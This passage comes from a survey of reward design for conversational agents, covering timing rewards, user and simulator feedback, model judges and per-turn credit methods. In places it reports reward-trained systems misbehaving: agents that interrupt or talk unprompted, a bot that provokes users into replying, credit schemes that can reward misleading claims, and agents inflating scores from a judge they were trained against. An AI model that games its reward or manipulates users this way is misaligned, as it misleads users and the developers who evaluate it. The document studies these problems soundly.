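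Ordinary GRPO made the agent quicker but much pushier. Its total reward rose during training while its interruption score fell, so the multiplication didn't prevent this. Its language also got worse. When a user suggested talking about exercise routines, it rambled about a friend's dog and kept saying "you know". Because every word in an attempt gets the same credit, the agent can learn to repeat whatever it happened to say at a good moment. ASPIRin reduced the share of repeated two-word phrases from 11.7% to 5.4%.

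ASPIRin improved only modestly on Moshi itself, though. On a second set of pauses, taken from synthetic speech, it took over slightly more often than Moshi (48.2% against 46.7%). Hsiao and colleagues had already achieved a much larger improvement without any training, cutting Moshi's takeovers on those pauses from 98.5% to 46.7% by adding a three-second delay to the prompt. The experiment is clearer evidence of how a timing reward can damage an agent than of how much it can help.

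Moshi's interruption in the *Instruct-FD* transcript would also earn the full reward. Moshi started 0.16 seconds after the user paused and overlapped the user's next words by 0.56 seconds, so it met both one-second limits.

Hu and colleagues looked more closely at whether training teaches a model to tell interruptions from backchannels, or only makes it stop more or less readily. They gave a reward for stopping within two seconds of an interruption and for talking on through a backchannel, then tested four models on recorded human speech. They also had users ask one question and then stay silent for 100 seconds. One of the models, Lychee-FD, had these results:

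| Training | Stops for an interruption | Wrongly stops for a backchannel | Talks into the silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.3% | 50.5% | 2.5% |
| Ordinary GRPO | 61.3% | 0.3% | 100% |
| GRPO, credit only while speaking | 73.1% | 0.7% | 0% |
| Window likelihood | 95.9% | 12.8% | 0% |

After ordinary GRPO, the model almost never stopped for "uh-huh", but it also ignored more than a third of real interruptions. It talked for an average of 46 seconds during the silence, sometimes answering questions nobody had asked. The reward did not cover silence, but GRPO gave credit to every decision in the attempt, including the decision to start talking. Giving credit only to decisions made while the model was speaking stopped it from talking during the silence.

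Window likelihood, the researchers' own method, calculates the chance of stopping instead of estimating it from repeated attempts. If the model makes K decisions within the two seconds and stops at each with probability pₖ, the chance that it stops at all is

S = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − p_K)

With probabilities of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, S is 1 − 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.72. Training raises log S after an interruption and log(1 − S) after a backchannel. Training this way helps most when the model is badly wrong. If S is 0.02 after an interruption, all 16 attempts in a GRPO group will usually fail, and the model learns nothing from them. For Lychee-FD, 72% of the training examples gave GRPO no signal.

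Window likelihood reduced both kinds of error on all four models, while no version of GRPO did so on more than one. The comparison somewhat favours the new method, because Hu and colleagues didn't tune GRPO's settings separately and trained it on 8 to 16 times fewer distinct examples. They also didn't check whether the models' responses made sense.

*HiPLEX* (2026) adds a separate reward for content, with a model judge scoring each transcribed reply from 0 to 2. Li, Wu and colleagues reward only timing, but limit training to short windows around changes of speaker, backchannels and interruptions. Their method, DuplexPO, separately scores starting a turn, giving a backchannel and yielding to the user. The score for starting a turn is highest when the agent begins at the moment a human speaker did in the recorded conversation, and falls as the gap between the two start times grows.

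On one set of recorded conversations, DuplexPO reduced the average error in starting time from 0.98 to 0.69 seconds. In a test with hesitant speakers, it cut the delay from 7.33 to 0.24 seconds and interruptions from 8% to 5%. The model also did slightly better than before on all eight tests of knowledge, reasoning and following instructions. A Gemini model rated its timing better in 76.9% of comparisons on the first set of conversations, but it judged transcripts and timestamps, and people may react differently to the sound. Li, Wu and colleagues also acknowledge that good timing varies between speakers, languages and cultures. A reward based on one group's timing could make the agent seem slow to some callers and rude to others.

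### When a question is worth the interruption

Suppose the customer asks for a refund for Friday's order, but she ordered twice on Friday. The agent could guess which order she means, or it could ask, "Was that the pizza at lunch or the curry in the evening?" The question interrupts a simple request, but most people would want the agent to ask if guessing would be wrong half the time.

The usual success reward strongly favours asking the question, which adds 10 points on average for a penalty of 1. Under the Interaction Quality reward, each point of Interaction Quality is worth five turns, so asking increases the average reward only if it raises the final Interaction Quality score by more than 0.2 on average. Whether it does depends on when the customer notices the mistake. If she notices at once and needs three turns to correct it, guessing adds 1.5 turns on average and probably lowers the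 score, so asking is also the smoother choice. If she notices only when she reads her next bank statement, the conversation looks perfectly smooth and the agent loses a point for asking.

An agent trained on Interaction Quality doesn't necessarily stop checking what the user wants. In the dialogue that received a 4, the system asked twice whether the user wanted international food, because the first answer was only "international". The second check didn't count as a repetition because the feature for repeated questions compares each question only with the one just before it, and another question came in between. But in the Cambridge hotel results at the 15% error rate, the system trained on Interaction Quality needed 6.5 turns instead of 7.3 and succeeded much less often, as one would expect if it had skipped some useful checks, although there could be other reasons.

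The problem is harder in speech, where the agent may need to cut in. If a caller is reading out the number of a card the agent knows has expired, interrupting is kinder than waiting politely for all sixteen digits. Hsiao and colleagues' reward would penalize a long enough overlap whatever the reason for it, and Li, Wu and colleagues note that their timing scores can miss the user's intent and the content of the conversation. A developer could exempt necessary interruptions from the penalty, but identifying them requires knowledge of the task, which a score based on rhythm and repetition doesn't include.

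## Who does the scoring: users, simulated users and model judges

Callers can judge whether an interruption was worthwhile, which a timing reward doesn't measure. This seems a good reason to have users score conversations. Developers who do this usually ask how satisfied the user was, but satisfaction depends on more than efficiency, politeness and smoothness.

### What satisfaction includes

User satisfaction is how pleased a person feels with a conversation. It depends partly on smoothness, politeness and efficiency, but also on the outcome and the person's expectations and mood. A customer who expected to fight for her refund might be delighted with late-delivery conversation A (curt, refund issued), while a customer used to excellent service might find it insulting. Ratings also depend on when the developer asks for them. The customer in conversation D, who believes her refund is on its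 way, would probably give the agent the top mark that evening and the lowest a week later, when the refund hasn't arrived.

In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026), 451 people played the customer in 165 τ-bench tasks and then judged whether the task had succeeded. They also rated the agent's efficiency, the number of questions it asked, the effort of answering them, how human it seemed and how well the interaction flowed, and said whether they would use it again.

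These judgments were only weakly related to τ-bench's reward of 0 or 1. This supports the argument for rewarding more than task success, although faulty answer keys in this version of the test may explain some of the mismatch.

### What each scorer can see

Developers can ask the user for a rating, infer one from the user's behaviour, or leave the scoring to a simulated user or a model judge:

| Scorer | What it can take into account | Cost | Typical errors |
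|---|---|---|---|
| The user's rating | The whole experience, including wishes the user never wrote down | The user's time, and many users won't answer | Ratings tend to be high, vary with mood and miss problems that appear later |
| The user's behaviour | Only what the user does next, such as thanking the agent, complaining or leaving | Very little once people use the agent | The same behaviour can have opposite causes |
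| A simulated user | The conversation and its own instructions | Computing time | It may be too patient, too forthcoming or too easily pleased |
| A model judge | The transcript, plus the tool calls if the developer includes them | Computing time | It has its own tastes in style and doesn't experience the wait or the effort |

The user isn't always the best informed of these, because a judge may also have the record of tool calls.

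A simulator's mistakes can also do more damage than a judge's, because they affect which conversations the agent has as well as how those conversations are scored. If simulated customers never get angry, the agent gets no practice with angry customers.

### A robot with three different rewards

Song, Okafuji and colleagues (2026), in *What you reward is what you learn*, compared three signals with real people. They put a 28-centimetre humanoid robot called Sota in a Japanese shopping mall for 12 days, where it gave directions and chatted with visitors. It could speak slowly, at normal speed or fast, and give concise or detailed replies, which made six ways of speaking. It picked one for each conversation and then received a reward of 1 or 0 under one of three rules:

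- **User rating:** 1 if the visitor rated their satisfaction 6 or 7 out of 7. The researchers set the bar this high because visitors in their earlier studies had tended to give high ratings.
- **Conversation closure:** 1 if the conversation ended with thanks or a goodbye.
- **At least two turns:** 1 if the visitor spoke at least twice, with a reply from the robot in between.

Visitors entered their ratings on a tablet. For the other two rewards, three of the researchers watched the robot's camera feed and voted after each conversation.

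The robot learned by Thompson sampling, a much simpler method than GRPO. For each way of speaking, it keeps two numbers, α and β. A reward r of 1 or 0 updates them like this:

α ← α + r  and  β ← β + (1 − r)

So α grows with each success and β with each failure. Before a conversation, the robot draws a plausible success rate for each way of speaking from a distribution with these parameters, and uses the one with the highest draw. When there are few results, the draws vary widely, so the robot keeps experimenting until it has more evidence.

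Each reward covered 467 to 480 conversations. The table shows how often the robot chose each way of speaking and how often it then earned the reward:

| Way of speaking | User rating: chosen / rewarded | Closure: chosen / rewarded | Two turns: chosen / rewarded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow, concise | 9% / 40.9% | 20% / 33.3% | 42% / 59.6% |
| Slow, detailed | 8% / 48.7% | 2% / 0% | 2% / 25.0% |
| Normal, concise | 20% / 63.3% | 31% / 39.2% | 21% / 55.6% |
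| Normal, detailed | 50% / 60.8% | 22% / 36.2% | 4% / 50.0% |
| Fast, concise | 3% / 37.5% | 24% / 38.6% | 6% / 44.4% |
| Fast, detailed | 9% / 55.8% | 2% / 0% | 25% / 59.8% |

When rewarded with user ratings, the robot learned to speak at normal speed, which it did with 70% of visitors. With the closure reward, it learned to be concise about three quarters of the time. With the reward for two turns, it learned two opposite styles, slow and concise or fast and detailed. Song and colleagues suggest that slow speech makes visitors feel free to ask questions and that fast, detailed speech gives them more to respond to. But a visitor might also speak twice because the first answer didn't help. None of the rewards depended on whether visitors found the shop they were looking for.

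Some of these lessons are based on little data. The two closure rates of 0% come from only nine and eight conversations, because Thompson sampling soon stops choosing an option that starts badly. In another 450 conversations, the robot chose how to speak at random. Slow, detailed speech led to closure in 21 of 72 of these conversations, and fast, detailed speech in 35 of 74. Under the closure reward, the other four ways of speaking had success rates within 6 points of one another, too close to rank with confidence.

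The evidence that visitors preferred normal to slow speech is stronger. Visitors gave high ratings in 61.5% of conversations at normal speed and 44.6% at slow speed, and the random conversations showed a similar gap (59.7% against 41.1%). But in the random conversations, fast speech did best on all three measures. Song and colleagues caution that most of the random conversations took place on holidays and most of the others on weekdays, so the visitors probably differed. The three rewards also ran on different floors or at different times, which could account for some of the differences in their results.

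The researchers then looked for effects of the setting, such as whether visitors came alone or whether a crowd was watching. Their statistical models estimated 114 effects. Ten had a p-value of about 0.05 or less, and chance alone would produce about six. One of the ten showed people on their own giving lower ratings than groups. If this effect is real, a robot could get higher ratings just by meeting more groups.

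### Learning from what users do next

Most users don't fill in a survey, but they all react to the agent's reply in some way, even if only by leaving. In *Sentiment Adaptive End-to-End Dialog Systems*, Shi and Yu (2018) used callers' sentiment as a reward at every turn because they considered it a direct reflection of satisfaction. They labelled 517 turns of calls to a bus information system and found 254 neutral, 253 negative and only 10 positive, so satisfaction with a system like this apparently shows mostly as a lack of annoyance. They trained a program to detect sentiment from callers' voices, words and behaviour, and the most useful behavioural clue was how often the caller had interrupted so far. In simulated calls, adding sentiment to the reward shortened the dialogues and raised task success.

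Pang, Roller and colleagues (2024), in *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue*, had far more data, with 3.1 million messages from people to Meta's BlenderBot chatbot. For each of several signals, such as a long or joyful answer, they trained a classifier to predict whether a reply from the bot would produce it. The bot then wrote 20 possible replies and sent the one with the highest score, so the researchers didn't need reinforcement learning. Crowd workers compared these replies with the original bot's, and GPT-3.5 checked them for bad behaviour:

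| Signal | Wins minus losses against the original (percentage points) | Controversial replies | Unfriendly replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original bot) | – | 17.0% | 9.0% |
| The user answers at all | −1.0 | 24.5% | 12.5% |
| An answer of at least 20 words | +12.0 | 17.0% | 12.5% |
| A positive answer of at least 5 words | +6.5 | 9.5% | 6.0% |
| A joyful answer of at least 5 words | +9.5 | 8.5% | 6.0% |

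People clearly preferred the bots designed to get long or joyful replies from users. The bot designed to get any reply at all was no better than the original and much more controversial. Pang and colleagues suspect that it provoked people into writing back. Word count also doesn't distinguish a long reply that shows interest from a tirade. Meta has also trained chatbots on users' "Love" reactions to messages.

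More recent methods score the agent from the user's next message in different ways. *User Preference Modeling for Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) uses keywords. Words such as "incorrect" or "redo" subtract a point, and "thanks" or "continue" add at most one point. Matching keywords takes almost no computation, but it would give the agent in conversation D a positive reward, because the customer thanks it for a refund it never issued.

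*Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) gets more out of a complaint. In its example, a user asks whether water is wet and wants only "yes" or "no". The model answers "YES, water is wet" and the user objects. The method then calculates how the objection would have changed the probability of each token the model wrote:

score = log p(token, given the objection) − log p(token, without it)

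Suppose the comma after "YES" had a probability of 0.6 without the objection and 0.05 with it. Its score is log(0.05/0.6), or about −2.5, so training makes the comma less likely. The word "YES" would keep roughly the same probability, so its score would be near zero. The model therefore learns which part of the answer was wrong, whereas a single low rating would count against all of it.

In *Towards Better Agents for Multi-Turn User Interaction*, Zhao and colleagues add their credit for customers' reactions to the usual GRPO score for success:

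A = A_success + 0.5 × A_reaction

A_reaction compares the reactions at the same point in different attempts at a task. It can still provide a training signal when the attempts all succeed or all fail, as they did in 39% of groups for the smaller model and 31% for the larger.

The reactions help only if the developer matches them to the right part of the conversation. In single-run tests on the smaller model, shifting every reaction by one place lowered the average success rate from 39.4% to 33.9%, slightly below the rate from training on success alone. Swapping praise and blame lowered it to 15.1%.

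Zhao and colleagues think reactions are most informative when the customer can see what the agent's work achieved. In phone support, where the gains were largest, the customer can report whether the phone works, but an airline customer can't see whether the airline's database is correct. A customer who changes her mind also counts as −1, though her reaction has nothing to do with the agent.

A bigger limitation is that no real user took part. The simulated customer produced a hidden label with every message, such as "confirm" or "challenge solution", and the reward came from these labels. Real customers don't label their messages, so a deployed system would have to infer their reactions from what they write. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) trained on a fixed collection of real conversations and the feedback in them. It predicts larger gains from a deployed model that keeps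 learning from its own users.

### Why simulated users are a weak point

Zhou and colleagues used their 451 participants to check how closely 31 simulators resembled people. For each kind of behaviour, they compared how much of it the simulator showed (M) with how much people showed (H):

similarity = 100 × 2 × min(M, H) / (M + H)

For example, if 20% of real customers repeat themselves but only 5% of simulated ones do, the similarity score is 100 × 10/25 = 40. An overall index averages four such scores for behaviour, one for how often the agent succeeded and one for how well the ratings matched. The best simulator, based on DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0. Separate groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with one another in the same way.

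The simulated customers tended to give all their details at once, seldom seemed unsure and all wrote in much the same style. When the agent made a mistake, they quietly tried something else, where a person might have complained. This is a serious fault in a simulator for interaction rewards, because the agent would learn from complaints that it had been annoying. Simulated users also rated the agent too generously. GPT-5.1's ratings were higher than people's by 55% of the scale for human-likeness and 18% of the scale for overall quality.

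Task success doesn't reveal these faults. *UserProxyBench* (2026), which tests simulators in τ-bench tasks, describes a simulated customer who states her phone number before the agent asks for it. The agent then skips part of the job and still earns the full reward. But *UserProxyBench* measures whether simulators follow their instructions, and a simulator could do that perfectly without resembling a person.

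Simulators can also make an agent look worse than it is, so making them less helpful would not fix every error. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) compared simulators with people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria on τ-bench's retail tasks. Simulated users made the agent look too good on moderately difficult tasks and too weak on the hardest ones. Changing the model that played the user changed the agent's success rate by up to 9 percentage points. Of the groups studied, simulators were the worst substitutes for speakers of African American Vernacular English and Indian English. An agent tuned to these simulators could serve such customers badly without the developer noticing.

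### Judging a simulator by what it teaches

A simulator can be useful for training without imitating users perfectly. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) trained copies of a small Qwen assistant with 3 billion parameters against different simulators and compared the results with real people. They kept the judges, scoring criteria and training method the same.

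The two main simulators came from the same 14-billion-parameter model. One was instructed to play a user with a certain goal. Suh and colleagues trained the other to imitate the users in WildChat, a collection of real conversations with OpenAI models. The assistant held conversations of up to five turns with its simulator, and two model judges each scored the whole conversation from 0 to 10.

In the user study, which followed the procedure of CollabLLM's, 283 people worked on a blog post, a creative piece or a personal statement. They saw replies from two unnamed assistants side by side for at least five turns and chose the better one each time:

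| Comparison | How often people chose the first | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Trained with the role-player, against the original | 50.6% | 46.5–54.9% |
| Trained with the imitator, against the original | 58.1% | 54.3–61.8% |
| Trained with the imitator, against trained with the role-player | 57.3% | 53.4–61.1% |

Training with the role-player made no detectable difference to people, while training with the imitator brought a modest but real improvement. Participants often called the imitator-trained assistant more natural and engaged, though some found its replies too long. Many found the assistant trained with the role-player thorough but stiff.

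Suh and colleagues also tried to improve the role-player. They tested the trained assistants on WildBench, a set of 1,024 real conversations, with three new judges and a checklist for each conversation. The assistant trained with the basic role-player beat the original assistant 55.4% of the time. Starting with real users' opening messages raised this to 59.9%, and adding personalities such as "be impatient" raised it to 61.3%. The assistant trained with the imitator won 68.4% of the time. A larger imitator raised that to 75.0%, but larger role-players brought no significant gain.

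However, UserLM-8B, which also learned from WildChat users, scored only 62.0 on Zhou and colleagues' index, below most ordinary models told to play a customer. It is smaller than Suh and colleagues' imitator, and playing a customer with exact instructions is a different task from discussing a blog post. Still, the two results suggest that a simulator's resemblance to people on one kind of task may be a poor predictor of its value for training on another.

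Suh and colleagues tested writing help, where the assistant had no tools to use or company rules to follow. On WildBench, the imitator did not significantly improve numerical accuracy or code correctness, so an agent that issues refunds might benefit less from it than a writing assistant does.

### When one judge both trains and tests

Developers often use the same model to train an agent and to measure its improvement. GPT-5-Nano did both for PPP, and so did the estimator in the Interaction Quality simulations. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (2025), which is about search systems, calls this problem circularity. If a judge model scores long apologies highly, an agent trained on those scores will apologize at length, and its scores from that judge will rise even if customers see no improvement.

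Suh and colleagues' results show how much an improvement can shrink when the test moves away from the conditions of training. The first two rows give the judges' average score out of 100 before and after training:

| Test | Trained with the role-player | Trained with the imitator |
|---|---|---|
| Same judges, same simulator | 68.5 → 88.5 | 60.9 → 82.5 |
| Same judges, new simulator | 61.1 → 73.0 | 61.1 → 82.8 |
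| New judges, real conversations: wins against the original | 55.4% | 68.4% |
| Real people: wins against the original | 50.6% | 58.1% |

A developer who ran only the first test would conclude that the role-player had worked about as well as the imitator. Switching to a new simulator was enough to reveal a difference of almost 10 points between the two assistants, at far less expense than a user study. But the role-player's assistant still seemed to have improved by about 12 points in that test, which people couldn't detect. The tasks also varied between tests, so the judges and simulators don't account for all of the shrinkage in the measured improvement.

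*LLM-Evaluation Tropes* recommends having human raters rank the systems independently and measuring how far their ranking diverges from the model judge's. Switching to another model judge costs less than using human raters but may not remove the bias. *Preference Leakage* (2025) found that judges favour models trained on text from a model related to the judge, even though nobody had trained those models on the judge's scores. The bias was hardest to detect on subjective questions, and courtesy is among the most subjective qualities being scored here.

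## Scoring single replies and whole conversations

The developer also has to decide how much of the conversation each score covers. No single message in late-delivery conversation C (courteous but repetitive) is bad. "Could I take that order number once more?" is polite, and it's annoying only because the customer has already given the number. Efficiency and smoothness are properties of the whole conversation, but training can only change how likely the agent is to write each reply.

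A judge that scores replies one at a time, like the one behind Gao and colleagues' turn scores, can favour replies that look helpful but cause trouble later. If a customer who placed two orders on Friday asks for a refund on one without saying which, refunding one immediately looks more helpful than asking which she means, but a wrong guess may take three more turns to correct.

A single score at the end includes those extra turns but gives little information about which reply caused them. Researchers call this the credit assignment problem. Suppose a certain question raises the chance of success from 50% to 60%. Because so much else varies between conversations, a researcher would need almost 400 conversations with the question and as many without it to detect the difference reliably by the usual statistical standards. A GRPO group often has only eight conversations, but training pools the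 evidence from many groups, so the agent can still learn to ask the question, though slowly.

### CollabLLM: simulating the next few turns

Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, score a reply by what is likely to happen after it. They start with a reward for a conversation:

R = task score + interactivity − min(λ × tokens, 1)

The task score compares the final result with a reference, such as the correct answer to a maths problem. A model judge rates interactivity from 0 to 1, mainly for engaging with the user and asking relevant questions. The last part is a penalty for the tokens that the user has to read and write. Wu and colleagues set the penalty per token, λ, to 0.0001 for writing documents and 0.0005 for code and maths, so the penalty reaches its limit of 1 at 10,000 and 2,000 tokens respectively, and further tokens don't increase it. In the maths tests, the model wrote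 2,370 tokens per conversation on average even after training, so the penalty probably made no difference late in many conversations.

The value of a reply is the average reward over the conversations that might follow it:

value(reply) = E[ R(conversation so far + reply + next w turns) ]

Here w is the window, the number of future turns to simulate. Wu and colleagues used a window of two turns and simulated three futures for each reply, with GPT-4o-mini as the user. They gave the simulated user a specific goal but instructed it to begin with vague requests, make occasional mistakes and put in little effort.

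One version of the method then trains the model with direct preference optimization (DPO). The model writes several replies to the same message, and training makes higher-value replies more likely relative to lower-value ones.

The two Friday orders show how this works. The agent could write "I've refunded Friday's pizza" or "Was that the pizza at lunch or the curry in the evening?" These futures and scores are invented, with λ at 0.0005:

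| Reply | What happens in the next two turns | Task | Interactivity | Tokens | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refund the pizza | She meant the pizza and says thanks | 1 | 0.5 | 100 | 1.45 |
| | She meant the curry, and the agent corrects the refund | 1 | 0.3 | 400 | 1.10 |
| | She meant the curry, and the agent is still sorting it out | 0 | 0.3 | 400 | 0.10 |
| Ask which order | "The curry." The agent refunds it | 1 | 0.8 | 160 | 1.72 |
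| | "The pizza." The agent refunds it | 1 | 0.8 | 160 | 1.72 |
| | "The late one." The agent checks the times and refunds it | 1 | 0.7 | 300 | 1.55 |

The immediate refund has an average value of 0.88 and the question 1.66, so DPO makes the question more likely.

Three futures are a small sample, though. If the agent's guess is right half the time, one in eight sets of three will contain only right guesses, and the refund's value will then be 1.45. The question still has a higher value, but only because the judge rates it as more interactive. No practical window is long enough to include a customer noticing a wrong refund a week later.

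### What CollabLLM achieved

Wu and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B, a small language model, on three kinds of task. They compared it with the original model and with the same model prompted to ask clarifying questions. These are the results for the DPO version that kept generating new conversations during training:

| | Original | Prompted | CollabLLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents: overlap with the target text (BLEU) | 32.2 | 35.0 | 36.8 |
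| Code: tests passed | 9.3% | 11.0% | 13.0% |
| Maths: correct answers | 11.0% | 12.5% | 16.5% |
| Interactivity out of 100: documents / code / maths | 46 / 22 / 44 | 62 / 34 / 46 | 92 / 52 / 60 |
| Tokens written by the model: documents / code / maths | 2,490 / 1,590 / 3,400 | 2,180 / 1,510 / 2,900 | 2,000 / 1,310 / 2,370 |

The paper reports that task performance improved by an average of 18.5% relative to the prompted model, but the absolute gains were between 1.8 and 4 points. The trained model still got five out of six maths problems wrong. Interactivity rose by 46.3%, but the training had rewarded it directly. The drop in tokens is more convincing, because the model wrote less even though it asked more questions.

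To test whether looking ahead matters, Wu and colleagues also trained models on three rewards for the immediate reply: a judge's rating of helpfulness, the task score alone, and the full reward with a window of zero. On the document task, all three did worse than versions that looked one, two or three turns ahead. Longer windows generally helped, but the researchers settled on two turns to limit computation.

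For example, in one coding task, a user asks for a function that splits a text file into words. One reply immediately gives code that also removes common words, which the user didn't want. The other asks about the user's preferences. The helpfulness judge scored the code higher. Both replies got a task score of zero because the code was wrong and the question contained no code. With a window of two or three turns, the question scored much higher.

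The trained model also asked questions it didn't need to. Wu and colleagues gave the version trained on code a set of questions about short stories, some of them ambiguous. It asked for clarification on 52.8% of the ambiguous questions, compared with 16.3% for the original model. But it answered 72.3% of the clear questions directly, down from 90.4%. The reward may have encouraged the unnecessary questions, since questions that look relevant raise the interactivity score and short ones add few tokens.

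In the user study, 201 people each wrote a blog post, a story or a personal statement with one of the three assistants. CollabLLM raised satisfaction by 17.6% and cut the time spent by 10.4% compared with the original model. It was also 15.6% faster than the prompted model, which participants found repetitive. Ratings of the original model fell later in the conversation, while CollabLLM's rose. But at least one participant complained that CollabLLM asked for information they had already given, the same fault as in conversation C.

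No participant used a model trained on immediate rewards, so the study doesn't show how much of the improvement came from looking ahead. Another reason for caution is Suh and colleagues' finding that training with a role-playing simulator, the kind CollabLLM uses, made no detectable difference to people. They rewarded the conversation differently, though, so their study isn't a direct replication.

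### Sotopia-RL: scoring with hindsight

Another approach is to judge which messages helped after the conversation is over. *Sotopia-RL* (Yu, Qi and colleagues, 2025) applies this to SOTOPIA, a test in which two characters with private goals negotiate, persuade or cooperate. A model judge scores how well each character achieved its goal, from 0 to 10, and also rates qualities such as the characters' relationship.

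GPT-4o reads the finished conversation and rates how much each message contributed, from 0 to 1. The message's reward is this rating times the final score, so a message rated 0.5 in a conversation that scored 8 gets 4. Yu and colleagues do this separately for the goal, the relationship and the knowledge gained, then put the three rewards on a common scale and average them. During training, the agent's next message must be scored before the rest of the conversation exists, so the researchers train a reward model to predict the hindsight scores from the conversation so far.

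They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with several kinds of credit and tested it on 14 hard scenarios:

| How messages got credit | Goal score |
|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning (the model only imitated GPT-4o) | 6.76 |
| Every message got the full goal score | 5.61 |
| One chosen message got the full goal score | 6.64 |
| The messages divided the goal score between them | 6.74 |
| GPT-4o rated each message's contribution to the goal | 7.21 |
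| GPT-4o rated each message's contribution to the relationship | 7.24 |
| GPT-4o rated contributions to goal, relationship and knowledge | 7.81 |

When the model labelling the messages wasn't given the conversation's outcome, the agent scored only 6.69, so hindsight made a large difference. Rewarding the relationship alone raised the goal score as much as rewarding the goal itself, so an interaction reward helped with the task, at least in these scenarios.

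GPT-4o scored the agent trained on all three qualities 0.60 points above the one trained on the goal alone, but human raters scored it only 0.09 points higher (5.89 against 5.80). Credit based on outcomes can also reward dishonesty. Yu and colleagues point out that a misleading claim can help in a negotiation, and a company would not want its support agent to learn to make such claims.

### SAVOIR: dividing the credit fairly

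*SAVOIR* (Feng, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) replaces GPT-4o's assessment of each message with a calculation that uses the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a team's earnings. Members join the team one at a time, and each is credited with the rise in earnings when they join. That rise depends on who has already joined, so the rule averages it over every possible order.

Three messages can join a conversation in six orders. In one of Feng and colleagues' examples, a message adds 1.2 when it joins first (two orders), 0.8 or 1.0 when it joins second, and 0.6 when it joins last (two orders). Its Shapley value is the average:

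(1.2 + 1.2 + 0.8 + 1.0 + 0.6 + 0.6) / 6 = 0.9

SAVOIR estimates the value of a set of the agent's messages by deleting the agent's other messages and the partner's answers to them. The agent and a simulated partner then continue from what remains, and a judge scores the result. SAVOIR does this twice for each set and averages the scores. A conversation with ten agent messages has 1,024 possible sets, so the method samples at most 200 of them. Scoring one conversation can still take 400 simulated continuations.

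In a longer example, Mia wants to finish a video game level while Benjamin wants help with a speech. She says she needs to win, promises to help afterwards, offers to finish in five minutes and write him a detailed outline, and then closes the deal. The expected score is 5.0 without her four messages and 8.0 with all of them. The messages' Shapley values, in order, are 0.4, 0.8, 1.5 and 0.3, which add up to the 3 points gained.

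SAVOIR then rescales the values to run from 0 to 10, so the detailed offer gets 10 and the closing message gets 0, although it helped slightly. The least bad message in a disastrous conversation would also get 10. Deleting messages also creates some odd conversations, such as one where Mia's two offers are missing and she closes a deal that nobody has proposed.

The evidence that SAVOIR divides credit sensibly is stronger than the evidence that it trains a better agent. Five expert annotators found SAVOIR's credit fairer in 67.1% of comparisons and Sotopia-RL's in 15.7%. On the hard scenarios, with GPT-4o as the partner, the agent trained with SAVOIR scored 7.18. Feng and colleagues report a 7.5% improvement over Sotopia-RL, which scored 6.68 when they reran it. But Yu and colleagues had reported 7.17 for Sotopia-RL, which would leave almost no improvement. In Feng and colleagues' ablation,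 the agent scored 6.89 when trained with simulated futures but no Shapley values, and 6.96 with Shapley values but no simulated futures.

### InfoPO: credit for learning something

Kong, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *InfoPO*, give a message credit if the user's answer changes what the agent does next. They take the agent's actual next action and calculate its probability twice, once with the user's answer and once with the words "No information found." in its place:

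credit = average over tokens of [ log p(with the answer) − log p(without it) ]

Suppose the agent asks which Friday order the customer means, she says the curry, and the agent refunds it. If each token of the refund command had a probability of 0.9 with her answer and 0.45 without it, the question gets a credit of log 2, or about 0.69. In conversation C, the third request for the order number adds no new information, so the probabilities might be 0.90 and 0.88, for a credit of only 0.02. InfoPO can therefore give a repeated question less credit than a useful one without a rule against repetition.

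The method adds this credit to the usual GRPO score for the outcome:

A = A_outcome + β × g × A_information, where g = 1 / (1 + e^(σ/T))

Here σ is the spread of outcomes in the group, and β and T are settings. If every attempt has the same outcome, g is 0.5, and it falls as the outcomes differ more. With the settings for τ²-bench (β = 0.1 and T = 0.05), a single success in five attempts reduces g to about 0.0003. The information credit therefore has little effect unless all the outcomes are the same, but this is common. Early in training, 76.3% of the τ²-bench groups had identical outcomes for the 7-billion-parameter model.

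On τ²-bench, that model succeeded in 18.1% of phone tasks, 18.8% of shop tasks and 16.3% of airline tasks. The best of three other training methods reached 17.5%, 17.5% and 15.0%. The gain was larger on a programming test in which the user supplies missing requirements. InfoPO fully solved 42.6% of those tasks, and the best alternative solved 35.2%. The reward for information could not replace the outcome reward, without which the average score over all the tests fell from 0.455 to 0.312, not far above the untrained model's 0.267.

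A user's long answer to a vague question could also change what the agent does. Among the 10% of turns with the most credit, Kong and colleagues found that 58.8% asked for a specific detail the task needed and 12.4% were generic questions such as "How can I help you today?" When they removed g and kept the weight fixed, the shares were 32.3% and 31.2%.

The credit measures how much an answer changes the agent's behaviour, not whether the change is an improvement. If the customer misremembers her order number, the question still receives a lot of credit. InfoPO also doesn't account for the effort of answering. Asking for the number printed on a SIM card could receive as much credit as an easy question, whereas PPP's effort classes would penalize it.

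### When one score is enough

These methods all assume that finer credit is worth the extra effort. Qian, Liu and colleagues (*UserRL*, 2025) tested that assumption on eight sets of tasks with simulated users, including planning trips and guessing what the user has in mind. Most tasks award points for progress during the conversation. The researchers compared two ways of adding up the points and three ways of crediting individual turns.

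The total was either a plain sum or a discounted one, in which later points count for less. The results are average scores over all eight sets for Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters:

| Total for the conversation | Credit for each turn | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | Equal | 0.466 | 0.508 |
| Discounted | Equal | 0.527 | 0.565 |
| Discounted | The turn's own points, rescaled from 0.5 to 1 | 0.515 | 0.534 |
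| Discounted | The turn's points plus discounted later points | 0.490 | 0.554 |

Discounting the total added about 6 points out of 100 for both models. Neither of the more elaborate ways of crediting turns did better than equal credit. A good question often earns no points itself, so the rescaling rule gives it the same credit as a useless one. The rule based on later points gives more credit to turns just before a success, even if the decisive question came much earlier.

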